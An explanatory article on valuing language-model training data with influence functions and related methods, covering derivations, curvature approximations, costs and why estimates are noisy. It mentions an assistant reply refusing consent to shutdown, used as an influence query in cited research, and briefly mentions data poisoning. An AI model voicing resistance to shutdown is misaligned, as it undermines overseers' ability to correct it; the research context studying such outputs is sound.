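# Valuing LLM training data with influence functions and TracIn, and why the estimates are noisy

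## What it means to value a training example

Data valuation assigns a number to what a piece of data contributed to a machine-learning model. For a large language model (LLM), the data are texts, often billions of them, and the number represents a causal effect, the difference between how the model behaves and how it would have behaved without a given text. Researchers call the estimation of such effects training data attribution. The most direct method is to retrain the model without the text and compare the two models, but doing this for every text in a large corpus would take too much computation. Influence functions and TracIn need much less because they estimate the effect from gradients, the quantities used to update the model during training. Their estimates are noisy, partly because of approximation error, partly because training itself is random, and in large part because one text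 among billions usually changes the model very little.

### How an example enters a model

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts to lower a loss. The loss for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, so a probability of 0.5 means a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 means a loss of 2.30. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens.

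The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Stochastic gradient descent, the basic training procedure, moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction, over and over. At step $t$ it draws a batch $B_t$, a handful of training examples, and updates the parameters $\theta$ with the average of their gradients:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \cdot \frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla L(z;\theta_t)$$

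Here $L(z;\theta_t)$ is the loss on example $z$, and the learning rate $\eta_t$ scales the step. LLM developers mostly use more elaborate versions of this update, such as Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients.

An epoch is one full pass through the training set. Small models often train for many epochs, but LLM pretraining, the long first stage on general text, often lasts only about one, so a typical text appears in only one batch, at one step. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at particular steps. Anyone who studies the run later may have little else to work from.

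Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) observe in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that an example can affect the final model only through its gradients at the steps that used it. Those steps also alter every later one, which starts from slightly different parameters and computes slightly different gradients. By the end of training, the initial effect may have grown, faded or changed direction.

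### The contribution and its sign

A valuation needs a query, meaning the test text or output whose loss one wants to explain. The contribution of a training example $z$ to a query $q$ is the query loss without the example minus the query loss with it:

$$c(z,q) = L(q;\theta_{D\setminus z}) - L(q;\theta_D)$$

where $\theta_D$ are the parameters after training on the full dataset $D$ and $\theta_{D\setminus z}$ those after training on everything except $z$. When someone actually retrains the model to find this number, it is the leave-one-out effect.

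In an invented example, a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.50 after the words "The capital of Australia is", which is a loss of 0.693. If the model is trained without a certain travel article, the probability falls to 0.40 and the loss rises to 0.916. The article's contribution is 0.916 − 0.693 = +0.223, which is positive because the article helped. If a forum post about Sydney is removed instead, the probability rises to 0.55 and the loss falls to 0.598. The post's contribution is 0.598 − 0.693 = −0.095, which is negative because the post did harm. A single text in a real pretraining corpus would rarely change a prediction this much.

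Papers use different sign conventions for influence. Under Hammoudeh and Lowd's leave-one-out definition above, a positive score marks a helpful example. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, measure how the query loss changes when an example gets more weight, so a positive score marks a harmful example. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, subtract the measurement without the example from the measurement with it, so a positive score also marks a harmful example when the measurement is a loss. From here on, a positive score means the example is helpful, whichever convention the cited paper uses.

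A text's contribution also varies by task. The travel article may help with capitals but not with arithmetic. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, stress that the value of an example depends on the learning algorithm, the measure of performance and the rest of the training data. The dependence on the rest of the training data causes much of the difficulty discussed below.

### Choosing the counterfactual

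Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. "The model without this example" could therefore refer to many different models, and one has to decide which comparison the value should represent before computing it.

One option is to hold the randomness fixed, which Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, call single-model attribution. Both models start from the same initial parameters and see the data in the same order, but one is trained without the example, so any difference between them comes from the data. The experimenter must still decide how to handle the gap in the batch. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, let the affected batch shrink from eight examples to seven and left all later batches unchanged. Pulling an example forward to fill the gap would have shifted every later batch too,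 mixing the effect of removal with that of reordering. For a text that appears only once, the difference between the models is the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect, which depends on the step at which the text appeared.

The alternative is to average over possible runs. The contribution becomes the expected query loss of a model trained without the example minus the expected query loss of a model trained with it, where the expectation runs over initial parameters, data order and whatever else varies. Suppose that removing an article raises the query loss by 0.03 in one run, lowers it by 0.02 in another and raises it by 0.02 in a third. Over these three runs its average contribution is +0.01, yet it harmed the second model. Both statements are true and they answer different questions. Ilyas and Engstrom make the same point through the prediction error, which they split in two. A better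 attribution method can reduce one part. The rest is the spread between runs on the same data, and since the data did not cause it, no attribution to data can predict it. (Mlodozeniec and colleagues go further and study how an example changes the whole distribution of outcomes over runs, including its variance.)

Nor does the removed unit have to be a single example. It can be everything from one newspaper, or every copy of one text. Group effects matter because they often differ from the sum of the individual effects, and the simplest demonstration needs only two identical documents. Suppose that a corpus contains two copies of the only article that answers some query, and that training with and without them gives these (again invented) losses:

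| Copies left in the training set | Query loss |
|---|---|
| Both | 1.00 |
| First only | 1.02 |
| Second only | 1.02 |
| Neither | 1.80 |

Each copy has a leave-one-out effect of only 0.02, because the model can still learn the same information from the other copy. Removing both raises the loss by 0.80. A ranking by leave-one-out effect would put both copies near the bottom, although the model learns nearly everything about the query from the pair. They would rank this low even without estimation error, because 0.02 is the true leave-one-out effect of each copy.

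Such cases are common in web text. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, cites findings that 3–14% of tokens in corpora like Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, appear in near-identical form in several documents. Paraphrases and independent reports of the same event should have a similar but weaker effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that groups of related examples generally have a much larger total effect than the sum of their members' effects. The sum can also be too large. If a model needs two texts together to answer a query, removing either one loses the answer, so adding the two effects counts that loss twice. Many practical methods still score a group by adding up individual scores, which, according to *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026), discards all interactions between examples.

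The Shapley value, which Ghorbani and Zou brought to data valuation from game theory, accounts for redundancy by averaging over subsets of the other examples. The value of $z$ is the average amount by which adding $z$ to a subset before training lowers the query loss, with every subset size counting equally. If only the two copies are added or removed and the rest of the corpus stays fixed, a copy lowers the loss by 0.78 when added first and by 0.02 when added second, so each gets 0.40 and the two values sum to the full 0.80. Ghorbani and Zou give three conditions for fair valuation: an example that never changes performance gets zero, two interchangeable examples get the same value, and values add up across queries. Hammoudeh and Lowd count leave-one-out among the measures that satisfy all three, so Ghorbani and Zou appear to be mistaken in saying that it fails them. However, leave-one-out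 values need not sum to the total gain, as Shapley values do, and here they sum to only 0.04 of the 0.80. Computing Shapley values exactly takes up to $2^n$ training runs for $n$ examples, and the sampling method that Ghorbani and Zou propose still takes on the order of $n^2$, or a million runs for a thousand examples.

### Who wants such values

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) names debugging, data curation, and credit and compensation for rights holders as the main applications. These applications require different numbers.

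Data curators decide what goes into the next training run, and they usually keep or drop whole groups of texts, such as a website, a language, or everything below some quality threshold. The next model will also start from new random parameters, so curators need the effect of a group averaged over runs. Leave-one-out effects could mislead them. For example, a curator who threw out every text with an effect near zero would throw out both copies of the article in the table.

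Debugging usually starts from one model that has already done something odd. The engineer wants to know which texts caused that model's behavior, so the right quantity is the effect within its own training run. If the engineer plans to fix the problem by retraining from scratch, the right quantity is the average effect across training runs, because the new model will come from a new run. The average is also the right quantity for data poisoning, where an attacker plants harmful texts in a corpus. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that attackers do not know the initial parameters or the data order in advance and have to design texts that work across all of them.

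Payment is the hardest case, because it requires dividing a total among contributors. That favours the Shapley value, probably computed for whole sources rather than single texts. Ghorbani and Zou used it to value the patient records of 22 British health centres, and one centre's records had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. But the Shapley value is awkward for text, because it gives interchangeable examples equal value regardless of who wrote them. If one of the two copies in the table is the original and the other is a scrape of it on a spam site, each still gets 0.40.

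Some payment schemes may also not need such numbers. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) examine what creators, publishers, platforms, AI companies and users each want from attribution, and find that their interests often conflict. Blanket licences could meet some of the financial demands without tracing individual outputs to individual texts. But a writer who wants to build a reputation needs credit by name, which a blanket licence doesn't provide.

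### Why not simply retrain

Measuring the leave-one-out effect of every example takes one training run per example plus one on the full data. This is impractical with billions of texts and a model that costs millions of dollars to train once. Even one run per example would not be enough, because two models trained on the same data differ, often by more than a single text could account for. Each measurement therefore needs repeating, and according to Hammoudeh and Lowd, halving the error of an estimated effect takes about four times as many runs.

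Li and colleagues did the experiment properly, but on a very small scale. They used GPT2-small, a model with 124 million parameters, and a reduced corpus, from which they chose just 50 examples to remove. They trained the model with 50 random seeds (a seed fixes a run's random choices) on the full data, and again with each example removed in turn, so measuring 50 leave-one-out effects took 51 × 50 = 2,550 training runs. Doing the same for all 232,585 text blocks in their larger corpus would take more than 11 million runs, even with GPT2-small, which is tiny by current standards.

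The same retrained models can be used to value every example. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a scheme by Feldman and Zhang, who trained each model on a random subset of about 70% of the data, then compared the average loss of the models trained with a given example to that of the models trained without it. For a dataset of 50,000 images, 4,000 models were enough, but pretraining an LLM 4,000 times is infeasible.

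Retraining is therefore used mainly to check methods that need less compute, on small models, and the usual measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers retrain a model on many random subsets of its training data and, for each subset, add up the attribution scores of its examples to predict the model's output on a query. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs, averaged over queries. An LDS of 1 means the scores rank the subsets perfectly, and 0 means they don't help rank them. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, define the actual output as the average over training runs on the same subset, which in practice means several seeds per subset, because the output of a single run also depends on its random seed. The LDS measures only order, so a method whose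 scores are all ten times too large can still reach 1.

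## Computing an influence function score for a language model

An influence function estimates a training example's contribution from a single trained model. It computes how the best-fitting parameters would move if the example had slightly less weight, then extrapolates that movement to zero weight. Hammoudeh and Lowd trace the idea to early statistical work on outliers in linear regression, where one bad data point can move the fitted line arbitrarily far. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to deep learning.

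### Deriving the formula

Suppose that training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $N$ examples:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i;\theta)$$

Koh and Liang assume that this function is smooth and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). The derivation is easiest to follow under this assumption, but language models do not meet it, which distorts their influence scores in several ways.

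Now reduce the weight of one example $z$ by a small amount $\epsilon$, and let $\theta(\epsilon)$ be the new minimum:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) - \epsilon L(z;\theta)$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ this is the original model. At $\epsilon = 1/N$ the example's term cancels completely, so $\theta(1/N)$ is the model retrained without $z$. The gradient is zero at any minimum, which gives

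$$\nabla R(\theta(\epsilon)) - \epsilon \nabla L(z;\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

This equation ties the parameters to $\epsilon$ without giving an explicit formula for them. The implicit function theorem covers exactly this situation. Let $H = \nabla^2 R(\hat\theta)$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes its curvature. If $H$ has an inverse, then $\theta(\epsilon)$ changes smoothly near $\epsilon = 0$, and differentiating both sides of the equation gives its slope:

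$$\left[\nabla^2 R - \epsilon \nabla^2 L(z)\right]\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} - \nabla L(z) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = H^{-1}\nabla L(z;\hat\theta)$$

Removing the example means moving $\epsilon$ from 0 to $1/N$. If the slope stayed constant on the way, the parameters would shift by

$$\theta_{D\setminus z} - \theta_D \approx \frac{1}{N} H^{-1}\nabla L(z;\hat\theta)$$

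A small shift in the parameters changes the query loss by roughly the query gradient times the shift. Multiplying the two gives the influence function estimate of the contribution:

$$c(z,q) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L(q;\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z;\hat\theta)$$

Koh and Liang increase the example's weight instead of reducing it, so their expression has a minus sign. Many implementations leave out the factor $1/N$, which doesn't change the ranking of examples but makes the scores $N$ times too large as estimates of a loss difference. In the version that Li and colleagues use, the curvature is a sum over examples instead of an average, so its inverse already includes the factor.

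The two gradients show whether the example and the query push the parameters in the same direction. The inverse Hessian adjusts for the rest of the training data. In directions where the average loss curves steeply, even a small change in the parameters would raise it sharply, so dropping $z$ moves them very little. The same gradient moves them a hundred times as far if the curvature is 0.1 instead of 10. When Koh and Liang left out the inverse Hessian for a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image of the same digit as the test image was scored as helpful, although many were in fact harmful.

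### A worked example

A very simple model has one parameter, $\theta$, which estimates the centre of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. Let the loss on a number $x$ be $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so $\hat\theta = 4$. We want to know how much the 10 contributed to the loss on the query value 1.

The gradient of the loss is $\theta - x$, which is 4 − 1 = 3 for the query and 4 − 10 = −6 for the training example. The second derivative is 1 everywhere, so $H = 1$. With $N = 4$ the formula predicts

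$$c \approx \tfrac{1}{4} \times 3 \times 1 \times (-6) = -4.5$$

Retraining is easy here. Without the 10, the mean is 2, and the query loss falls from $\tfrac{1}{2}(4-1)^2 = 4.5$ to $\tfrac{1}{2}(2-1)^2 = 0.5$. The true contribution is 0.5 − 4.5 = −4. The formula gets the sign right (the 10 increased the query loss) but overstates the size by an eighth.

Two larger errors partly cancel to produce this gap. The first is in the parameter shift. The formula moves the mean by −6/4 = −1.5, from 4 to 2.5, but the true shift is −2. The estimate is too small because removing the 10 also removes a quarter of the curvature, and dividing −1.5 by the remaining 3/4 gives exactly −2. In the derivation, this correction is the term $\epsilon\nabla^2 L(z)$, which vanished when $\epsilon$ was set to zero. The second error comes from treating the query loss as a straight line with slope 3. The loss is a parabola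 whose slope falls from 3 to 1 as the estimate moves from 4 to 2. Over the true shift, the straight line gives a change of −6, while the parabola gives −4.

Both errors shrink quickly as the dataset grows. With a million numbers instead of four, each would supply a millionth of the curvature, and the mean would barely move. The errors therefore hardly matter for one text in a pretraining corpus. They become large again when someone uses the same formula to predict the effect of removing a large group, since half a corpus supplies about half of the curvature. For logistic regression, a standard correction divides the score by one minus the example's own share of the curvature. In the four-number case above, that divisor would be 3/4. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) starts from this corrected formula.

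### Making the inverse affordable

For a model with $p$ parameters, the Hessian has $p^2$ entries. Even for GPT2-small, that is about 15 quadrillion numbers, or 60 petabytes at four bytes each. According to Koh and Liang, forming and inverting the matrix takes on the order of $Np^2 + p^3$ operations.

Fortunately the score only needs the inverse multiplied by one vector, the query gradient. Once that product is available, each training example costs one gradient and one dot product. Koh and Liang compute the product iteratively, using the fact that multiplying a Hessian by a vector takes about as long as computing a gradient. Their faster method, now known as LiSSA, starts from the query gradient $v$ and repeats

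$$r_j = v + (I - H)\,r_{j-1}$$

with a fresh random sample of the data standing in for $H$ at each step. With a single parameter, $H = 0.5$ and $v = 1$, the sequence runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approaches 2, which is $v/H$. Accurate results often take thousands of steps, however, and every new query starts from scratch.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, avoided the iterations by fitting an approximate curvature matrix once, in a form that is cheap to invert. They began by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix:

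$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[J^\top H_y J\right]$$

Here $J$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs (its scores for every possible next token) with respect to the parameters, and $H_y$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. $G$ leaves out the full Hessian's other term, for the curvature of the network itself, which amounts to treating the network as linear around its current parameters. Without that term, $G$ never has negative curvature, and adding a small positive number to its diagonal (damping) guarantees that it has an inverse.

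A convenient way to estimate $G$ for a language model is to sample next tokens from the model's own predictions, compute the gradients for those tokens, and average the outer product of each gradient with itself. Using the real next tokens instead gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher, which has less favourable properties according to Grosse and colleagues. Methods that use less compute often use the empirical Fisher anyway, because they already need the gradients on the real tokens.

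### Kronecker factors and EK-FAC

The Gauss-Newton matrix is as large as the Hessian, so it needs compressing. Consider a layer of GPT2-small with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs. It has about 2.4 million weights, and its own block of $G$ has 5.6 trillion entries. But the gradient for a single token has a simple structure. It is the outer product of two short vectors: the layer's input activations $a$, with 768 numbers, and the gradient $s$ with respect to the layer's outputs, with 3,072. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) averages the two parts separately:

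$$G_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top \otimes ss^\top\right] \approx \mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top\right] \otimes \mathbb{E}\left[ss^\top\right] = A \otimes S$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. $A$ and $S$ together have only 10 million entries. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so a computer can invert the two small matrices without building the large one.

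A layer with 2.4 million weights has 2.4 million independent directions in which those weights can move. K-FAC requires the curvature in each direction to be the product of an eigenvalue of $A$ and an eigenvalue of $S$. The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, keeps the same directions but measures the curvature in each one by projecting sampled gradients onto it and averaging their squares. For a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, this means storing $M^2 + P^2 + MP$ numbers, which is 5.25 times the number of weights for the GPT2-small layer. Grosse and colleagues further split the matrices into blocks within each layer to fit their largest models into memory.

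EK-FAC still ignores curvature between layers, so it misses how a change in one layer alters the effect of a change in another. Its directions come from K-FAC, which assumes that activations and output gradients vary independently, and Grosse and colleagues also treated the tokens of a text as independent when they computed those directions. Zhu and Cangelosi give a bound on EK-FAC's error that depends only on how well it measures the curvatures, and conclude that the error is much smaller than LiSSA's in large models. But the bound assumes that the true matrix has the same directions as the approximation, so it leaves out any error from choosing the wrong directions.

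Grosse and colleagues also scored only the weights in the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. They held fixed the attention weights, which move information between tokens. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) gives an idea of how much accuracy this loses. In its test on a model with about 1.6 million of these weights, leaving out the attention weights, a quarter of the total, lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523.

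### The first results at 52 billion parameters

Once the inverse takes little compute, most of the compute goes to the training gradients. Computing them for every text in a pretraining corpus takes about as much work as pretraining itself, and a naive search repeats that work for each query. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways around this. One was to preselect the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this filter misses influential texts that use different words. The other was to compute each training gradient once and score it against hundreds of queries. To hold that many queries in memory, they multiplied each query's gradient by the inverse curvature and compressed the result to a matrix of rank 32, which caused negligible error.

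The researchers used these methods to study four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, and searched at least 10 million pretraining sequences of 512 tokens each. The largest earlier application they knew of was to a vision model with 300 million parameters.

The best-known finding is that the top-scoring texts are closer in meaning to the query in larger models. One query was an AI assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. In the 810-million-parameter model, the top-scoring texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Influence across languages was also stronger in larger models. Surprisingly, texts scored highly only if the phrases related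 to the prompt came before those related to the completion, and reversing the order brought the influence close to zero.

The sizes of the scores are at least as relevant to data valuation. A score of 0.1 means that adding another copy of the text would raise the probability of the whole completion by about 10%. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no text reached 1 for the eight queries whose distributions Grosse and colleagues plotted. They concluded that the completions drew on a great many texts rather than a small handful. Still, the influence was very uneven. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that these percentages are rough because they count only positive scores. If many texts raise or lower the probability more or less at random, their effects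 largely cancel, but summing only the positive ones makes them look like real influence.

Grosse and colleagues computed these scores for pretrained models, but many of the queries came from a larger model that had been further trained as an assistant. The scores therefore describe which texts made a pretrained model able to give a reply, and cannot explain why the assistant gave it. The researchers also did not retrain any of the large models to test the scores. Instead, they checked EK-FAC against a more local calculation around the trained parameters. By that measure, it was about as accurate as LiSSA, and it was much faster. Some of the highest-scoring texts looked irrelevant, typically when nearly all of their influence came from a few tokens. The researchers left most of these out of their examples, and could not tell whether they were errors or real effects.

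### Projecting gradients to a smaller space

EK-FAC has to recompute the full training gradients for every new batch of queries, because storing them would take too much space. Projection methods make the gradients small enough to keep on disk, so a new query requires only computing its own gradient and searching the stored ones. They multiply each gradient by a matrix that reduces it from $p$ numbers to $k$, with $k$ much smaller than $p$, and do everything else in the smaller space. The curvature matrix then has only $k^2$ entries, so inverting it directly is practical.

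TRAK, by Park and colleagues, uses a random projection. It first treats the trained network as linear in its parameters, which turns the problem into a form of logistic regression with the gradients as inputs. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) writes the resulting scores compactly as

$$\tau(q) = \phi(q)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top Q$$

where $\phi(q)$ is the projected query gradient, each row of $\Phi$ is the projected gradient of one training example, and $Q$ gives more weight to examples that the model still predicts poorly. These are gradients of the model's output, and $Q$ converts them into gradients of the loss. Park and colleagues found that they could drop the correction for the removed example's own curvature, the one that turns −1.5 into −2 in the worked example, without making the predictions worse. They also combine scores from a handful of trained models. On small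 image and language tasks, this made TRAK about as accurate as methods that need thousands of models, at between a hundredth and a thousandth of the computing time.

Random projection is awkward for LLMs because the projection matrix is enormous. For a model with 8 billion parameters and $k$ of about 4,000, it would take up 128 terabytes, according to Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*. Their method, LoGra, needs about 1 gigabyte. Like K-FAC, it uses the fact that each token's gradient is an outer product of activations and output gradients. LoGra shrinks these two vectors separately, say to 64 numbers each, before multiplying them together. Adding up the products over a text's tokens gives a projected gradient of 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers per layer, without storing the full gradient in memory. On a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and a dataset of a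 billion tokens, Choe and colleagues measured up to 6,500 times the throughput of EK-FAC.

The projection discards everything outside the smaller space. Choe and colleagues defend this by pointing out that damping already suppresses weak directions. If the damping is $\lambda$, a direction with curvature $\lambda_i$ keeps a share $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda)$ of its effect on the score. That share is 91% when the curvature is ten times the damping and 9% when it is a tenth of the damping. Projection replaces this gradual reduction with an abrupt cut-off. The argument works best for the version of LoGra that selects the strongest directions of the K-FAC factors. A random projection doesn't select directions by strength, and *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves that it can shrink the scores of truly influential examples more than those of unrelated ones.

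Chang and colleagues (2024) introduced TrackStar, which combines LoGra's two-sided projection with several adjustments. According to *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), it rescales gradients using the Adam optimiser's running averages and estimates curvature with a mixture of empirical Fisher matrices. It also scales gradients to unit length, which keeps texts with unusually large gradients from dominating the results. The scores then no longer estimate a difference in loss, so they can rank texts but not measure how much each one contributed.

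### Recent implementations and their costs

A larger projection preserves more of the gradient, but it takes more disk space, and the curvature matrix grows with the square of the projection's size. LoRIF, the 2026 method by Li and colleagues, compresses both the stored gradients and the curvature matrix. It stores each projected gradient, a small matrix, as two vectors whose product approximates it. For the GPT2-small layer described earlier, a projected gradient of 48 × 192 = 9,216 numbers then takes only 48 + 192 = 240 numbers on disk. For the curvature, LoRIF keeps the strongest few hundred or few thousand directions in each layer and treats the rest as having no curvature beyond the damping.

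In GPT2-small and OLMo-3-7B, the two vectors captured only 30–39% of the projected gradient's squared size. Li and colleagues still found this compression worthwhile because it freed space for a larger projection, which improved the scores more than storing each gradient accurately did.

They also timed the methods on the same task, scoring 232,585 training sequences for 487 queries with GPT2-small on one Nvidia H200 chip:

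| Method | Preparation | Storage | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 7 hours | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoGra, large projection | 37 minutes | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoGra, small projection | 16 minutes | 36 GiB | 16 seconds |
| LoRIF, low-storage setting | 18 minutes | 4.1 GiB | 3 seconds |

At the same projection size, TrackStar took the same space as LoGra and slightly longer per batch. In a separate timing test, LoGra with the large projection spent 96% of its query time loading gradients from disk, which explains why smaller files reduce query time so much. The scores that needed the fewest resources were much less accurate than EK-FAC's, with an LDS of 0.14 against 0.39.

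The largest model in these experiments was Apertus-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. Its index covered 3.8 million examples from the fine-tuning stage that follows pretraining. Li and colleagues describe it as the first influence function index of this size that can answer new queries without recomputing the training gradients. Building it on two H200 chips took 186 hours in the less accurate setting and 200 hours in the more accurate one. The less accurate index filled 334 GiB and scored 1,000 queries in under four minutes, while LoGra needed 1,815 GiB and 18 minutes. For OLMo-3-7B, with 2.2 million examples, the smallest LoRIF index took 68 hours to build, filled 81 GiB, and scored 1,000 queries in 36 seconds.

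People who know all their queries in advance don't need a stored index. Bergson, an open-source library from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, has a mode that runs through the training data once, scores each text as its gradient becomes available, and saves only the scores. This requires almost no storage, and the gradients need no compression. Quirke and colleagues recommend a stored index when there are many queries, and TrackStar in particular when the training set is large. Their library can also restrict the calculation to a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights sometimes trained in place of the full model. This cuts the size of each gradient by orders of magnitude, but the scores then cover only what the adapter learned.

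Bergson also handles queries about behaviours that have no single correct text, such as a tendency to give harmful advice. The user collects several of the model's responses to a prompt and has another language model rate how strongly each one shows the behaviour. The library weights each response's gradient by how far its rating is from the group's average, then combines the weighted gradients into the query gradient.

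All of these methods compute a gradient for every training text at least once. On Apertus-70B, this pass accounted for nearly all of the preparation time, 180 hours or more, even though Li and colleagues cut every example off at 512 tokens, which limited the whole set to at most 1.9 billion tokens. At the same speed, a pretraining corpus of 10 trillion tokens would take the two chips more than a century.

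## How damping, flat directions and unfinished training distort influence functions

The derivation of the influence function assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point, that training reaches it, and that the Hessian there has an inverse. Large networks generally meet none of these conditions. Damping makes the formula computable, but it also changes what the score estimates, and the sign of a score can depend on how much damping the researcher chose.

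### Which assumptions fail

Two parameters are enough to produce a flat direction. Let a model predict the product $ab$, and let its average loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-2)^2$. The settings (1, 2), (2, 1) and (4, 0.5) all predict 2 and have zero loss, so there is no single minimum. At (1, 2) the Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A small step in the direction (1, −2) hardly changes $ab$, so the loss has no curvature in that direction and the matrix has no inverse. Networks with more parameters than training examples have many flat directions, and others that are almost flat.

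Training also rarely ends at a minimum. Developers stop when they run out of compute or when the model starts to overfit. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), the final parameters are typically not stationary (the gradient is not zero), and the Hessian can then have negative curvature in some directions. Unfinished training also makes leave-one-out experiments hard to interpret, because a model that is trained further without an example changes partly because of the extra training. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found this problem on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. They trained a classifier and then continued for two epochs on the same data, which lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679 and raised the loss on another by 0.066.

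### How damping can change a score's sign

Suppose that a model has two directions, with curvatures 10 and 0.01, and that the training gradient is (1, 0.1) and the query gradient (1, −0.1). With damping $\lambda$ added to both curvatures, and without the factor $1/N$, the score is

$$\frac{1 \times 1}{10+\lambda} + \frac{0.1 \times (-0.1)}{0.01+\lambda}$$

| Damping | Steep direction | Nearly flat direction | Score |
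|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.100 | −1.000 | −0.900 |
| 0.01 | +0.100 | −0.500 | −0.400 |
| 0.1 | +0.099 | −0.091 | +0.008 |
| 1 | +0.091 | −0.010 | +0.081 |

The example helps along the steep direction and does harm along the nearly flat one. Both gradients are ten times smaller in the nearly flat direction, but dividing by its curvature of 0.01 makes the harmful term larger than the helpful one. Damping of 0.1 barely changes the steep term but removes nine-tenths of the other. The score changes sign at a damping of about 0.09, although the model and data stay the same.

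The right score depends on how long the retraining would last. Suppose someone drops the example and continues gradient descent from the trained parameters with a learning rate of 0.1. If the loss is exactly quadratic, then after $t$ steps a direction with curvature $h$ has covered a fraction $1-(1-0.1h)^t$ of the distance to its new minimum. The steep direction reaches its minimum in one step. The nearly flat one has covered 9.5% of the distance after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000, so the contribution is +0.005 after 100 steps, −0.53 after 1,000, and close to −0.9 in the long run. Damping of 0.1 gives nearly the same result as 100 steps of retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) draw the same parallel between damping and a limited number of training steps in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*

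Researchers often use a default damping value or try several. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) reports that as damping increases, the LDS often rises to a single peak and then falls, and proposes a way to choose the damping without retraining. The choice may matter less for ranking large groups of examples. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) varied the damping from 0.005 to 0.1 for small networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing, and the accuracy of ordinary influence scores changed only somewhat. But even when the ranking of groups is stable, the signs of individual examples' scores can change with the damping, especially if the scores are near zero.

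### Tests against retraining in small networks

Basu and colleagues tested when influence functions predict the effect of retraining. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and a network small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. They chose the test flower with the highest loss, removed influential training examples one at a time, and continued training from the trained parameters after each removal. They then compared the ranking of the changes in the test flower's loss with the ranking of the influence scores.

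Weight decay, a penalty on the size of the parameters, adds the same curvature in every direction, as damping does, but is already part of the training loss. With weight decay, the rank correlation was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian had no inverse, and with damping of 0.001 the correlation was only 0.508. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Approximating the inverse Hessian was only slightly worse than computing it exactly, so most of the error came from elsewhere.

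Basu and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger networks trained on handwritten digits. For the test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 in ResNet-50, a much deeper one. In the smaller network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, and it was much lower for training examples with modest scores than for those with the highest scores. Weight decay did not always help, as some networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, did better without it.

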